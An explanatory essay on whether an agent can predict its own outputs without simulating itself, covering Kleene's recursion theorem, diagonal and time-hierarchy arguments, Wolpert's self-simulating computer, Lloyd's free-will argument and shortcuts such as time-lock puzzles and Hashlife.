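# Can an agent predict its own outputs without simulating itself?

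## What self-prediction means, and what happens when a program runs itself

Self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own output before it produces that output. A chess program would predict itself if, before searching, it reported which move its search would return. So would a diner who correctly expects to order the soup. The subject has its roots in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out, and it also comes up in decision theory, the philosophy of action and research on artificial agents. An agent with access to its own program can find out what it will do by running that program, but the result is not a forecast if the run finishes only when the agent acts. The central question is whether the agent can get the answer sooner, or with less computation, in another way.

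A program is a finite list of instructions, and its source code is the text of that list. The program takes an input, carries out instructions one at a time and, if it halts (stops), returns an output. Each elementary instruction it carries out counts as one step, so every run that halts has a step count. A program is deterministic if the same input always leads to the same steps and the same output. Here, a deterministic agent is a deterministic program whose input x is everything the agent has observed and whose output A(x) is what the agent does. An agent that flips coins also fits this definition if we treat the results of the flips as part of the input.

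Two programs can give the same outputs in very different numbers of steps. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one by one takes about a million steps, while the formula x(x + 1)/2, with x = 1,000,000, gives the same total in three. Doing all the additions is an example of brute force, which means finding an output by carrying out every step of the program that produces it. The formula is a shortcut, a method that needs substantially fewer steps. In self-simulation, a program applies brute force to itself by running a full copy of its own code step by step and reading off the output.

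### How a program can contain its own text

To run itself, a program needs its own source code, and it isn't obvious that a program can have that. A program that quotes itself in full and also does something with the quotation seems to need to be longer than itself.

A program whose only output is its own source code is called a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is an English version: *Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part. The first copy of the phrase is the command, and the quoted copy is the text the command applies to.

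*Automata, Computability, and Complexity* (Lynch, 2010), a lecture course at MIT, builds the same thing from two parts, A and B. Part B takes the text of any program M and writes the text of a longer program, "print the text of M, then run M on it". Part A prints the text of B. When A runs and passes its result to B, B writes "print the text of B, then run B on it", which is the text of A followed by B. The whole program stays finite because A stores the text of B, while B works out the text of A from its input instead of storing it. Such a program can also be short. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) mentions a self-printing C program that is 80 characters long.

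Printing is only one thing to do with one's own text. The general result is Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. According to Moschovakis, in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Kleene stated and proved it in the last two lines of a section of a short paper. In words: take any computable task that needs two things, the text of some program and an ordinary input. Then there is a program that performs this task on its own text. In symbols, for every computable function f of two arguments there is a program e such that, for every input x,

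$$\varphi_e(x) = f(e, x)$$

where $\varphi_e$ stands for whatever function the program e computes. (The two sides agree even where no output exists: if one side never halts, neither does the other.)

The proof uses a function freeze(q, y), which returns the text of the program obtained by fixing the first input of a two-input program q at the value y. Let p be the program that, on inputs m and x, computes f(freeze(m, m), x), and let e be freeze(p, p). Running e on x means running p on the inputs p and x. By the definition of p, this yields f(freeze(p, p), x), which is f(e, x).

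The same construction works when f does something other than print. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) obtains the quine by letting f be "print this text", and obtains John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a machine that builds a copy of itself, by letting f be "construct the machine that this text describes".

Fenner points out that a machine produces its own description during the first part of its run, rather than starting with one in memory, and that this takes a fixed number of steps. However, the theorem supplies only the program's text. An agent with its own source code has a self-model, in the broad sense of a structure inside it that it can use to answer questions about itself, but it may still have no prediction of what it will do.

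### Program S

The obvious way to get from the text to the output is to run the text. Let S be the following program. On input x:

1. Obtain the source code of S.
2. Run S on x.
3. Return the result.

Kleene's theorem guarantees that S exists, and Fenner sets it as an exercise. On input x, S fetches its text and starts an inner run of S on x. The inner run does the same, and so on. No run reaches step 3, because each is waiting for the run it started to finish. Counting steps also shows that S never halts. Suppose S halted on x after t steps. Those steps would include a complete brute-force run of S on x, which takes at least t steps, plus at least one step to fetch the code. So t would be at least t + 1, which is impossible for a finite number.

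S is odd because its definition doesn't rule out any answer. It requires only that S(x) equal S(x), which is true whatever S(x) is. If someone added a rule to the machine, "when a run starts an identical run inside itself, treat the inner result as 7", S would return 7, and 7 would be a correct report of what S returns. The same would be true of 8 if the rule used 8 instead.

S's endless run has nothing to do with this looseness or with a hidden paradox, as a comparison with two similar programs shows. The first, which Lynch discusses, runs itself on its own input and adds 1 to the result. The second, added here for comparison, halves the result instead.

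| After running itself on x and getting n, the program returns | Condition on the output | Outputs that meet the condition | What happens when it runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n (program S) | n = n | every number | never halts |
| n/2 | n = n/2 | only 0 | never halts |
| n + 1 | n = n + 1 | none | never halts |

For the halving program, 0 is the only fixed point, meaning a prediction that stays true after the program has taken it into account. One line of algebra finds it, but running the program does not. The program that adds 1 has no fixed point. Lynch notes that this leads to no contradiction, because a program that never halts never returns anything. A contrarian agent, which learns a prediction of its act and then does something else, resembles this case. All three programs fail because each needs the result of its own run before that run can finish. The failure of self-simulation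 is therefore very weak evidence about whether a correct self-prediction exists.

### Runs of one's own code that do end

Small changes to S make it halt, and each change costs something.

Suppose S has a budget, so that the new program runs itself on x for at most 1,000 steps, returns the result if there is one, and otherwise returns 0. This program halts, but the inner run can never finish within the budget. If it finished after t steps, the outer run would also have to finish after t steps, because it is the same program on the same input. But the outer run needs those t steps plus the steps for fetching, so this is impossible. The budget therefore always runs out, and the program always returns 0. In a trivial sense, it has reported its own output correctly. But if the default were 5, it would report 5 just as correctly, so the 1,000 simulated steps contribute nothing to the answer.

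Having a program run itself on a different input is far more useful, and programmers do it daily. Lynch gives a program that returns 0 on an empty string of letters, and on any other string removes the first letter, runs itself on the rest and adds 1. On "cat" it runs itself on "at", which runs itself on "t", which runs itself on the empty string. The results come back as 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the program computes the length of its input. Fenner's version computes factorials by calling itself on n − 1. These programs halt because every inner run has a smaller input than the run that started it, and a smallest input exists. However, an inner run only shows what the program does with a smaller input, such as "at" when the original input is "cat", so no run gets information about itself.

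The same device works where the inputs differ only by chance. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study games in which each player submits a program that can read every player's source code, including its own. Oesterheld devised one such program in 2019 for the prisoner's dilemma, a game where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and makes the same choice as the simulated opponent. When it plays against a copy of itself, it runs its own code, and that inner copy may run the code again. But every level has a fresh chance ε of answering immediately, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is one in ten, the chain has nine nested simulations on average. The first level to answer cooperates and the levels above copy it, so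 both players cooperate.

This breaks down with three players who each simulate the other two. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is 1.8 for the same ε, and the tree of simulations may grow forever. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having the program first draw a random number T. It then gives the simulated programs a shortened list of random numbers, which places them on an earlier "time step". A program on the earliest time step answers without simulating any others, so the tree is never deeper than T. As in the string-length program, the inner runs get a smaller input. A player learns how its code behaves with other random numbers, which is a guide to its actual behaviour only to the extent that the random numbers don't affect it.

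A program can also rerun its own code after it acts. Suppose an agent outputs its action at step t and then replays the first t steps of its program from the stored input. The replay ends because those steps contain no replay. It can be used to check or explain what happened, but it doesn't predict the action, which has already been taken.

### The objection from memory

Apart from the problem of endless runs, people who doubt that an agent can model itself often argue that the model would be too big. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about, unlike idealised agents that stand outside it and can be any size. In *Embedded World-Models*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's publication of the part on how such agents represent the world, Demski and Garrabrant write that "An agent can't fit inside its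 own head." They argue that, because the agent is part of its environment, a complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself.

Suppose the agent's memory has n bits and its self-model occupies m of them, with m smaller than n. The agent has 2^n possible states, but the self-model has only 2^m possible patterns, so some patterns must stand for more than one state. Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle. For an agent of 10 bits with a self-model of 6, there are 1,024 states and 64 patterns, an average of 16 states per pattern. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves a related result in physics, that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance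 affects how they evolve.

The count is correct, but it applies to a part of the agent that tracks every state the whole agent could be in, and prediction rarely needs such a part. For a deterministic program, the source code, the input and a step number together determine the complete state at that step, and they can be much shorter than the state itself. For example, a laptop with 64 billion bits of memory might run a program of 8 million bits on an input of 8 million bits. Even a step number as large as 2^100 adds only about 100 bits, so the full description is about 16 million bits, or 1/4,000 the size of the memory whose contents it determines. This doesn't violate the pigeonhole principle, because such descriptions cover only the states that this program reaches on inputs of this size, which are a tiny fraction of the memory's possible states.

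Demski and Garrabrant accept something close to this reply. They note that an agent smaller than its world might still contain the right model of it, including the true physics and starting conditions, but be able to infer the consequences only very roughly. They call this logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, such as the output of a known program.

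So a short description makes a program easy to store, but running it still takes steps and memory. A copy of the laptop's program that runs in full needs about as much memory as the original, and a laptop already running the original may not have enough left. On a real machine, S stops with an error once the nested copies fill the memory, instead of running forever.

The objection from memory and the objection from time are independent, and that error message is probably one reason people merge them. S would still return nothing if it had unlimited memory, by the step count above, and an infinitely fast processor would not let 64 patterns represent 1,024 states.

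### A universe that simulates itself

The merged version of the two objections also appears in the debate over whether our universe is a computer simulation. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that nobody can simulate a universe from within it, however powerful the computer. Part of the argument is that an accurate simulation may contain an intelligent species that builds a computer to simulate a universe, and so on in an endless regress. The paper finds nothing that rules out simulating a universe from outside.

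Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proved that a universe could contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including itself. The 2024 preprint, *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, gives the details. Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and an environment, which is everything else. Time advances in discrete steps, the laws are deterministic, the environment has finitely many states, and the computer can extend its memory by any finite amount as needed. If the environment starts in state w and the computer starts with program n, the function g(Δt, w, n) gives the state of both after time Δt. Wolpert's two main assumptions are that a computer can calculate g and that the computer inside the universe can run any program.

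For a fixed Δt, the function that takes a program text n and an environment w and returns g(Δt, w, n) is computable, so Kleene's theorem applies to it. The theorem gives a program n* that, on input w, computes g(Δt, w, n*), the state at time Δt of a universe whose computer started with n* itself. When the computer runs n*, the program reads in its surroundings and halts after finitely many steps with the complete state of the universe at Δt in its memory. This works for every Δt and every starting environment, though a different Δt needs a different program because the number is written into the code.

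The program S runs forever because it needs the result of its own completed run. Wolpert's computer avoids this because it needs only the state of its own run at time Δt, when that run is still under way. By then the simulated computer has started its own simulation, the computer inside that simulation has made less progress, and only finitely many levels have begun.

Wolpert also proved that the computer always finishes later than Δt if the environment has more than one possible state. Suppose it had finished by Δt. A computer that has finished keeps its output in memory unchanged, so at Δt its memory would hold a description of the whole universe at Δt. That description includes the full contents of the memory plus at least one bit about the environment, so it would be too long to fit in the memory. The computer therefore finishes predicting the universe at Δt, including its own state,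 only after Δt has passed.

Some of Wolpert's examples show how limited a successful self-simulation can be. In one, the computer stores the starting state of its environment and then only counts until Δt. Afterwards it calculates the environment's state at Δt and adds its own state at that time, which is known because the computer was only counting. In another version, the computer continuously calculates past states of the universe in order, but it produces each result only at the next moment in the sequence, so its perfect record always lags behind the present.

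The theorem refutes the claim that nothing can simulate a whole of which it is a part, but it is weak support for self-prediction. It also requires memory that can always grow, and Wolpert offers it as a logical possibility, without arguing that our universe meets the conditions. The proof that the answer comes late depends on the computer having to output everything, including its own memory. If the same computer only has to predict a single bit, such as whether the first cell of its memory will hold a 1 at noon, the argument about length no longer applies. A program that never changes that cell could give the right answer well before noon.

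### Four parts of a prediction

Whether an agent can predict itself depends on what it must predict, for which inputs, in how many steps, and by when. Let A be the agent's program, q a question about its output, X a set of inputs, and t a number of steps. A procedure P predicts A on q over X within t steps if, for every x in X, P correctly answers q about A(x) in at most t steps and before A produces its output.

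The question q can be anything from "what exactly is the output?" to "is it an even number?", and some of these questions may be far easier to answer than others. If a program calculates with whole numbers for a month and then doubles the result, anyone who reads its last line knows at once that the output will be even, but finding the exact number may still take a month.

The range X matters because prediction is trivial for a single input. If A halts on that input with a short answer, there is a tiny program that prints that answer, although finding out which program does so is a separate problem. P has to track what A does only when it must predict A's outputs over a range of inputs. Impossibility proofs usually cover all inputs, but an agent may care only about those it is likely to meet.

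The natural baseline for a predictor's running time is the number of steps A itself takes on the same input. Brute force takes at least that many steps, and a shortcut takes substantially fewer.

A prediction can come early without taking less computation than the run it predicts. Someone with a computer ten times as fast as the agent's can run the agent's whole program and get the answer first. An agent can also run its own code in full on Monday, on a situation it expects to face on Tuesday. Tuesday's input will then include the memory of Monday's run, so the prediction holds only if that memory doesn't change what the agent does. But when the agent makes the prediction during the same run that produces the act, the steps of the prediction are part of that run. To come early, the prediction must then take fewer steps than the whole run, so the agent can't get it by running its whole program.

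## Diagonal arguments against self-prediction, and how far they reach

Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that no agent can count on predicting its own outputs before producing them. Most of their arguments are diagonal arguments, which assume a general predictor and then describe an agent that does the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts for it. The predictor's forecast for that agent must be wrong, late or missing. The arguments differ in how the agent gets the prediction, and this determines most of what they prove.

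### Predictions that reach their subject

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even a machine obeying classical physics could not fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in Popper's papers. Two amount to the claim that the machine lacks enough information about itself, which resembles the objection from memory. The third relies on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper asked whether a machine could predict today that tomorrow it will be able to settle whether the information it then holds is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer can build a machine that answers all such mathematical questions with an error message, which the machine can predict.

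In 1960 the physicist Donald MacKay considered what happens when people learn a prediction about themselves. Suppose an observer works out from a diner's brain that she will order the soup, and tells her. She now has a belief she lacked when the observer did the calculation, so the calculation may no longer be right. MacKay concluded that her choice stays logically indeterminate until she makes it, even in a deterministic world. He counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not she heard or believed it. Rummens and Cuypers find this standard implausible, since what people do often depends on what they have heard. By MacKay's standard, no statement about a future human action would be true or false, even one that comes true.

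MacKay's example shows that a revealed prediction may fail, but only a contrarian agent guarantees that it will. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When the box is given the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Such a box is easy to build, and nothing about it is random or mysterious.

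Rummens and Cuypers put the case in symbols. Let P be the prediction and A the act, each either 0 or 1. The predictor succeeds if P = A. Two conditions together make success impossible:

- The prediction reaches the agent before it acts, with enough time left to respond.
- The agent has a disposition to defy it, so that A = 1 − P.

The prediction would then be correct only if P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. More knowledge or computing power would not help. As Ismael observes, anyone simulating the box needs to know its input, but that input is the result of the simulation.

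Some writers in the 1960s and 1970s treated this as a race in which the predictor revises its prediction, the agent revises its plan to defy it, and whoever calculates faster wins. Rummens and Cuypers point out that the predictor can win only by waiting until the agent has no time left to react, which hardly counts as predicting. They therefore require the prediction to be made a definite interval before the act.

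The problem disappears if the agent has no wish to defy the prediction. Rummens and Cuypers describe a "fatalist" agent that does whatever it hears it will do, so every prediction it hears comes true. They also describe a man who hears that he will help his neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, sees no reason not to, and helps. In general, if an agent responds to a prediction P with the action A = f(P), a correct prediction is a fixed point of f.

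A simple count suggests that rules with a fixed point are common, though Rummens and Cuypers regard them as exceptional. With two options there are four possible rules: always 0, always 1, do as predicted, and do the opposite. Only the last has no fixed point. With n options, the share of rules without one is (1 − 1/n)^n, which rises towards about 37% as n grows. The count shows that an act can depend on a prediction without making the prediction false. It doesn't estimate how often revealed predictions fail, because real agents don't draw their reactions at random.

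The contrarian box is also compatible with determinism. Takács argues that the paradox makes an omniscient predictor impossible "even in a Platonic sense" and determinism self-contradictory, which seems too strong. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. The box will then do 1. Anyone can work this out in advance, including the predictor, but the predictor can't print the right answer where the box will read it.

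An agent's prediction of its own act arises inside the agent, but whether it reaches the part that chooses the act depends on how the agent works. Imagine a program that writes a prediction p, either 0 or 1, in one memory cell and then does 1 − p. Any prediction it writes in that cell will be wrong. But once it has written 0, it can work out that it will do 1 and record this in another cell, which the part choosing the act never reads. The second record is a correct self-prediction, made before the act. Even an agent built to contradict its predictions can therefore predict itself if it can store a prediction where it won't affect the act.

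### No program predicts every decider

The box needs someone to feed it a prediction, but an agent that has the predictor's program can work out the prediction itself. The philosopher Michael Scriven used such an agent in a 1965 argument. The same idea underlies Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

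Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies Turing's proof to decisions. A decider is a program that takes a problem k and either answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, or runs forever without answering. A program's text can be read as a number, so one decider can receive another's number as its problem. Decider d's answer to problem k is d(k). A perfect predictor would compute the function f(d, k), which equals d(k) if d answers and F, for "fail", if it never does.

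Suppose some program computes f. Then we can write another decider, g, which on input k computes f(k, k) and returns 0 if the result is 1, or 1 if the result is 0 or F. In Lloyd's notation, g(k) = NOT f(k, k). When g is given its own number, its output always differs from the prediction f(g, g), so no program computes f.

The word "diagonal" comes from a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem. The entries f(k, k) lie on its diagonal. Since g reverses each of these entries, every row, including the one that should describe g, differs from g in at least one column.

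The proof assumes that the predictor always answers. *Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) gives a version in which it may not answer. A contrarian program R runs the predictor on R itself and waits for the result so that it can do the opposite. To avoid a contradiction, the predictor must run forever on R, so R never reaches a decision. A brute-force predictor, which runs the decider and reports its output, behaves this way. It gives the right answer for every decider that reaches a decision and no answer for the others.

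The halting argument rules out a predictor that always answers and is always right. It doesn't apply to an agent that must act by a known deadline, because anyone can run its program until the deadline and see what it does. Lloyd accepts this, noting that uncomputability results assume unlimited time and memory and may not apply to real deciders.

Nayakar and Srikanth go much further, identifying free will with an uncomputable process outside physics that ordinary machines could not simulate. But their argument shows only that no program can predict every agent without fail. It does not show that any agent does anything uncomputable, since R is itself an ordinary program whenever the predictor is one.

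### Deciders with a deadline

For agents that must act by a deadline, it matters how long a prediction takes. Hartmanis and Stearns laid the basis for studying this in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965), where they measured a program's running time as a function of the size of its input. Their time-hierarchy theorem shows that, with enough extra time, programs can solve problems that they can't solve with less. Lloyd adapts the proof to deciders.

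Suppose each decider has a limit of T steps, where T may grow with the length of the decider's text and the problem. If the decider hasn't answered by then, its answer counts as no. In Lloyd's example, a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point must fight. Let f(d, k) now be d's answer to k under this rule. A program can compute f by running d on k for up to T steps and reporting the result. Could a faster program always compute f within T steps?

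Suppose a correct general method f never took longer than T steps, and again let g(k) = NOT f(k, k). To compute g, a program copies k, runs f and flips the answer. If we ignore the little extra time that copying and flipping take, as Lloyd does, g also meets the deadline, so f(g, g) must equal g(g). But g(g) is NOT f(g, g) by definition. This is a contradiction, so every correct general method must sometimes take longer than T steps.

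Consider a predictor that is correct but slow. When g runs on its own number, it starts the predictor and waits for a forecast to contradict. The deadline passes before the predictor finishes, so g's answer counts as no. The predictor later outputs "no", which is correct because the forecast came too late for g to contradict it. The theorem therefore uses the same argument as the red and green box, with "in time" now measured in steps. A predictor that is both fast and general would give g a forecast early enough for g to falsify it.

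Unlike the halting argument, the proof also gives a single agent whose outputs no program can predict with a large shortcut. Let G be a decider with a longer time limit that computes g by brute force. No program p, however specialised, can match G on every input within T steps, because p either answers wrongly or takes more than T steps when the input is its own text. But the only inputs the proof shows to be hard for p are the texts of p and of equivalent programs, such as copies with useless instructions added. It gives no reason to expect hard cases among the inputs that an ordinary agent meets.

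### A computer's question about its own answer

Faster hardware could run T steps in an instant, but Wolpert proved a result in 2000 that holds at any speed. *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II* states it as "No physical computer is predictable to itself." Wolpert later proved a theorem under which a computer can simulate the universe that contains it.

Wolpert defines a question as an assignment of an answer to each possible history of the universe. A physical computer is anything whose condition we can interpret as an input and as an output, where the output consists of a question and an answer. A computer C can predict a system if, for each yes-or-no question about that system's output, some input makes C give the right answer. Wolpert limits the questions slightly to exclude some that no computer could be asked. The standard is generous because the computer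 may be infinitely fast, it may reach the right answer by accident, and its output may even contain the wrong question.

No computer C meets this standard for itself, as we can see by asking it "Is C's answer 0?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If C answers 1, its answer is not 0, so the right answer was 0. If C answers 0, the right answer was 1. Either answer is wrong, whatever input C is given.

Wolpert's theorem assumes the least about the computer, and in that respect it is the strongest of these results. But it rules out very little, because C counts as predictable to itself only if it can answer every question in the class. A chess computer could correctly report every move it will make tomorrow and still fail this test by missing one other question. If we change the question to "Is C's answer 1?", both answers become correct, just as every output satisfied the condition on program S.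 The result is consistent with Wolpert's later theorem, in which the computer's output describes the universe at a moment before that output existed.

In the same paper, Wolpert shows that two computers cannot both predict each other if any input to one can occur together with any input to the other. If they could, the first could report what the second will answer while the second reported the opposite of what the first will answer, which is a contradiction. However, he gives examples of such pairs in which one computer does predict the other.

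### Lloyd's step from all deciders to one

Lloyd wants these results to explain why people feel free. Before we have thought a decision through, we don't know what it will be, and Lloyd argues that this is unavoidable. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Human decision processes obey the laws of physics, and a digital or quantum computer can in principle simulate those laws.
2. For each human decider there is therefore a program that makes the same decisions.
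3. No general method can work out what every decider will decide by a deadline without sometimes taking longer than the deadline allows.
4. A decider therefore cannot know her decision in advance "without effectively simulating the entire decision making process".
5. Such a simulation takes at least as much effort as the decision itself.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Step 3 is the time-hierarchy theorem: for every general predictor, there is some decider and some problem on which the predictor is slow. Step 4 is about one particular decider and the decisions she actually faces, so it requires that every method of predicting her be slow on those decisions, which the theorem doesn't show.

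For example, a decider might calculate digits of π until just before the deadline and then answer no, whatever the problem. Step 3 is true in a world that contains this decider, yet anyone who has read the last line of its program can predict its answer at once. The decider can do so too, if it reads that line before starting on π.

Step 4 also confuses how long a calculation takes with what it does. Even if every method of predicting a decider took as long as the decider does, it would not follow that every method simulates her. Lloyd also overstates the result when he writes that a predictor must put in at least as much effort as the decider "on average". The theorem guarantees that some cases are slow, but it does not establish a bound on the average.

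Lloyd considers deciders that answer questions about themselves. He gives each decider the ability to run any decider's program, including its own, and applies the diagonal argument again. This shows that no single method answers the question for every such decider in time, but many deciders may still have an easy way to answer it about themselves. Lloyd summarizes the result as "it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself". This is true of literal self-simulation, as counting the steps of program S showed, but whether an agent must simulate itself to predict itself is still in dispute.

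The best counterexample comes from an appendix to Lloyd's own paper, taken from his 2006 book *Programming the Universe*. For years Lloyd and his wife went to lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu at length, feeling that anything was possible, but he always ordered a half portion of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice, as his wife knew he would.

She predicted her husband's order without simulating his brain. She had noticed that his long deliberation at Josie's always ended in the same order, so she could predict it in almost no time. This shortcut might have failed at another restaurant, or if the kitchen had run out of chile. She only needed to predict his lunch order at Josie's, whereas a general predictor of deciders would have to handle those other cases too, along with deciders that run the predictor and do the opposite.

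Lloyd tells the story to show that a choice can be inscrutable to the chooser but not to others. However, the theorems don't distinguish between the chooser and anyone else. Lloyd applies the effort required by step 5 to anyone who wants to know the decision, "including the decider herself", so if his wife could avoid it, the theorems do not prevent Lloyd from avoiding it too. He had been at all the same lunches, so he had the same evidence of his habits. Perhaps someone who is still deciding cannot use that evidence in the way a spouse can, but that would be a fact about deliberation, and the diagonal argument does not establish it.

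Lloyd could reply that he usually adds the words "in general", and his claims are correct if they mean that no decider has a method that works in general. But the feeling he set out to explain occurs when someone is choosing from a particular menu, and that person doesn't need a general method to predict their choice.

Ismael criticises Lloyd on different grounds. She argues that our inability to predict our decisions has nothing to do with how much computation they take. Even if an accurate simulation of your decision process took little computation, you could learn its result and then do something else. In her view, this ability to override any revealed prediction explains our sense of freedom better than the halting problem does.

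Ismael is right that we don't need a theorem about computing time to explain how contrarian agents defeat predictions. But the ability to defy a prediction makes it fail only when the agent uses that ability. If Lloyd's wife had told him what he was about to order, he could have ordered the soup out of spite, or ordered the rellenos anyway. Ismael's point shows that advance knowledge of one's own choice is fragile, but it rules out such knowledge only for agents with a settled disposition to defy predictions.

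### An outsider with slightly more time

Aaronson (2013) concludes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that such arguments do not protect people from being predicted by others. The time-hierarchy theorem may stop a predictor with no more computing power than the person being predicted, but the predictor needs only a little more to avoid this limit.

The theorem is close to tight, since general prediction is possible in hardly more time than the theorem's minimum. According to Lloyd, Hartmanis and Stearns's method for computing g takes on the order of T² steps, or about a trillion for a decider limited to a million steps. Later work reduced this greatly. Aaronson notes that a program taking about n^2.0001 steps on inputs of length n can simulate any program that takes n² steps. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,000,700 steps against 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors, which could matter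 more than the exponent in practice.

Alice must also keep Bob from learning the prediction before he acts, because he might defy it. Aaronson suggests that she put it in a sealed envelope, which Bob opens after he has acted, or send it in encrypted form and release the key later. Bob would then learn that Alice had known all along, and Aaronson expects this to change Bob's view of himself about as much as an open prediction would. The envelope removes one of the two conditions that the contrarian case needs, which is that Bob knows the prediction before he acts. Alice's extra computing power also removes this condition, because if Bob tries to run her program himself, he will not finish before he has to act.

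Bob has no such advantage over himself, so running his whole program would not give him an early answer. Alice's main difficulty, according to Aaronson, is that she may be physically unable to gather enough information about Bob's brain without disturbing it. A program with access to its own source code doesn't have that difficulty, but to predict its output early it needs a faster method than running itself in full. Alice could run Bob's whole program if she had the information.

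### A limit on knowing one's own limits

A more recent argument combines undecidability with chaos. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, considers an agent made up of a reasoner, a predictor and an internal model, which tries to forecast a chaotic environment. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If the agent measures the starting state with error ε, and λ is the growth rate, then after time t the error is at least Cεe^(λt) for some constant C. The forecast becomes useless once the error exceeds a tolerance δ, which gives the horizon

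$$H(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\delta}{C\varepsilon}$$

If errors grow at a rate of 1 per day and the tolerance is a million times Cε, the horizon is about 14 days. Measuring ten times more precisely adds only about 2.3 days.

Ganguly's main proposition is that the agent's reasoner can't compute, for arbitrary chaotic environments, how far ahead the agent can predict accurately. "For arbitrary" qualifies this claim as "in general" qualifies Lloyd's. Under the proposition, an agent could still find its horizon in the one environment it inhabits. Ganguly's formula gives an upper limit on that horizon if the agent knows the constants.

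The argument is also less secure than the older ones. Ganguly's proof sketch relates the agent's task to the halting problem but doesn't show how to turn an arbitrary program into a chaotic environment whose horizon would reveal whether the program halts, which a full proof along these lines would need. Ganguly also appeals to Gödel to conclude that at least one combination of reasoner, predictor and model can't prove some true statement about its own accuracy. This again leaves open whether any given agent has that limitation.

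Even a complete proof would concern how far the agent's forecasts about its surroundings reach, and an agent can know what it will do without knowing that. For example, a weather program may be unable to determine whether its forecasts stay accurate for nine days or ten, yet correctly predict that it will print a forecast at six o'clock.

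## Whether a given program has a shortcut

The diagonal arguments show that no fast method predicts every program. But an agent predicting its own next action only needs a method that works for one program, and some programs have shortcuts that are much faster than running them.

Consider an agent at a fork in the road. Its program starts with the number 2 and squares it t times, after each squaring keeping only the remainder on division by 77. It then goes left if the last number is odd and right if it is even. In symbols, it acts on the parity of

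$$2^{2^t} \bmod 77$$

where "mod 77" means "the remainder on division by 77". The full number is always even, but its remainder may be odd. If t is 1,000,000, brute force takes a million squarings.

An agent that knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can do much better. Leonhard Euler proved that if p and q are different primes and neither divides a, then a raised to the power (p − 1)(q − 1) leaves remainder 1 on division by pq. In this case the power is 6 × 10 = 60, so only the exponent's remainder modulo 60 matters. From 2^2 onwards, the remainders of the powers of 2 modulo 60 repeat in the cycle 4, 8, 16, 32. Since 1,000,000 is a multiple of 4, the exponent 2^1,000,000 leaves remainder 16. Finally, 2^16 = 65,536 = 77 × 851 + 9, so the remainder on division by 77 is 9, which is odd, and the agent will go left.

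With a number as small as 77, the agent doesn't even need the factors. If it writes down its results, it gets 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4. The 4 has come up before, so the sequence will repeat 4, 16, 25, 9 forever, and every fourth squaring gives 9. Since a million is a multiple of four, the agent can tell after five squarings that the millionth will give 9.

Hashlife, an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in 1984, uses repetition to speed up Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead and changes according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Hashlife divides the grid into blocks, works out how the middle of each block develops, and stores the result. Whenever an identical block turns up, at any place or time, it looks up the stored result, and it combines these results to cover larger blocks and longer times. It can jump ahead billions of steps without losing accuracy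 when a pattern has a lot of repetition, but blocks rarely recur in disordered patterns, where storing and looking up results may take more time than it saves. Whether this shortcut helps therefore depends on the input as well as the program.

### A shortcut that exists but is hard to find

If 77 is replaced with a number N of several hundred digits, the product of two large primes, the sequence of remainders still repeats eventually, but normally only after far more squarings than anyone could carry out. The cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used this in 1996 to make a time-lock puzzle, a message that nobody can read until a computer has worked for a chosen time. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes, so she can reduce the exponent and get the answer at once. Everyone else sees only N and has to square t times. Extra processors hardly help, because each squaring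 needs the result of the previous one. The scheme depends on there being no other quick way to get the answer, which its inventors assumed but did not prove.

Suppose the agent's source code contains N but not its factors. Even with its complete program, the agent can't tell in advance which output it will produce, while the engineer who chose the primes can work it out quickly. The agent has no advantage here over anyone else who has read its code.

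However, a shortcut does exist. A program only slightly longer than the agent's, with the two prime factors of N written into it, can compute the answer quickly for every t. The agent doesn't have that program, but if it factored N once, however long that took, it could use the shortcut from then on. Having a shortcut is a mathematical property of a program, but an agent's ability to find it depends on what the agent knows and how much work it can do beforehand.

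### Irreducible processes

Some processes may have no shortcut. In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term computational irreducibility for processes whose outcome nobody can find with much less work than running them takes. He conjectured that most processes have no shortcut directly to the nth step.

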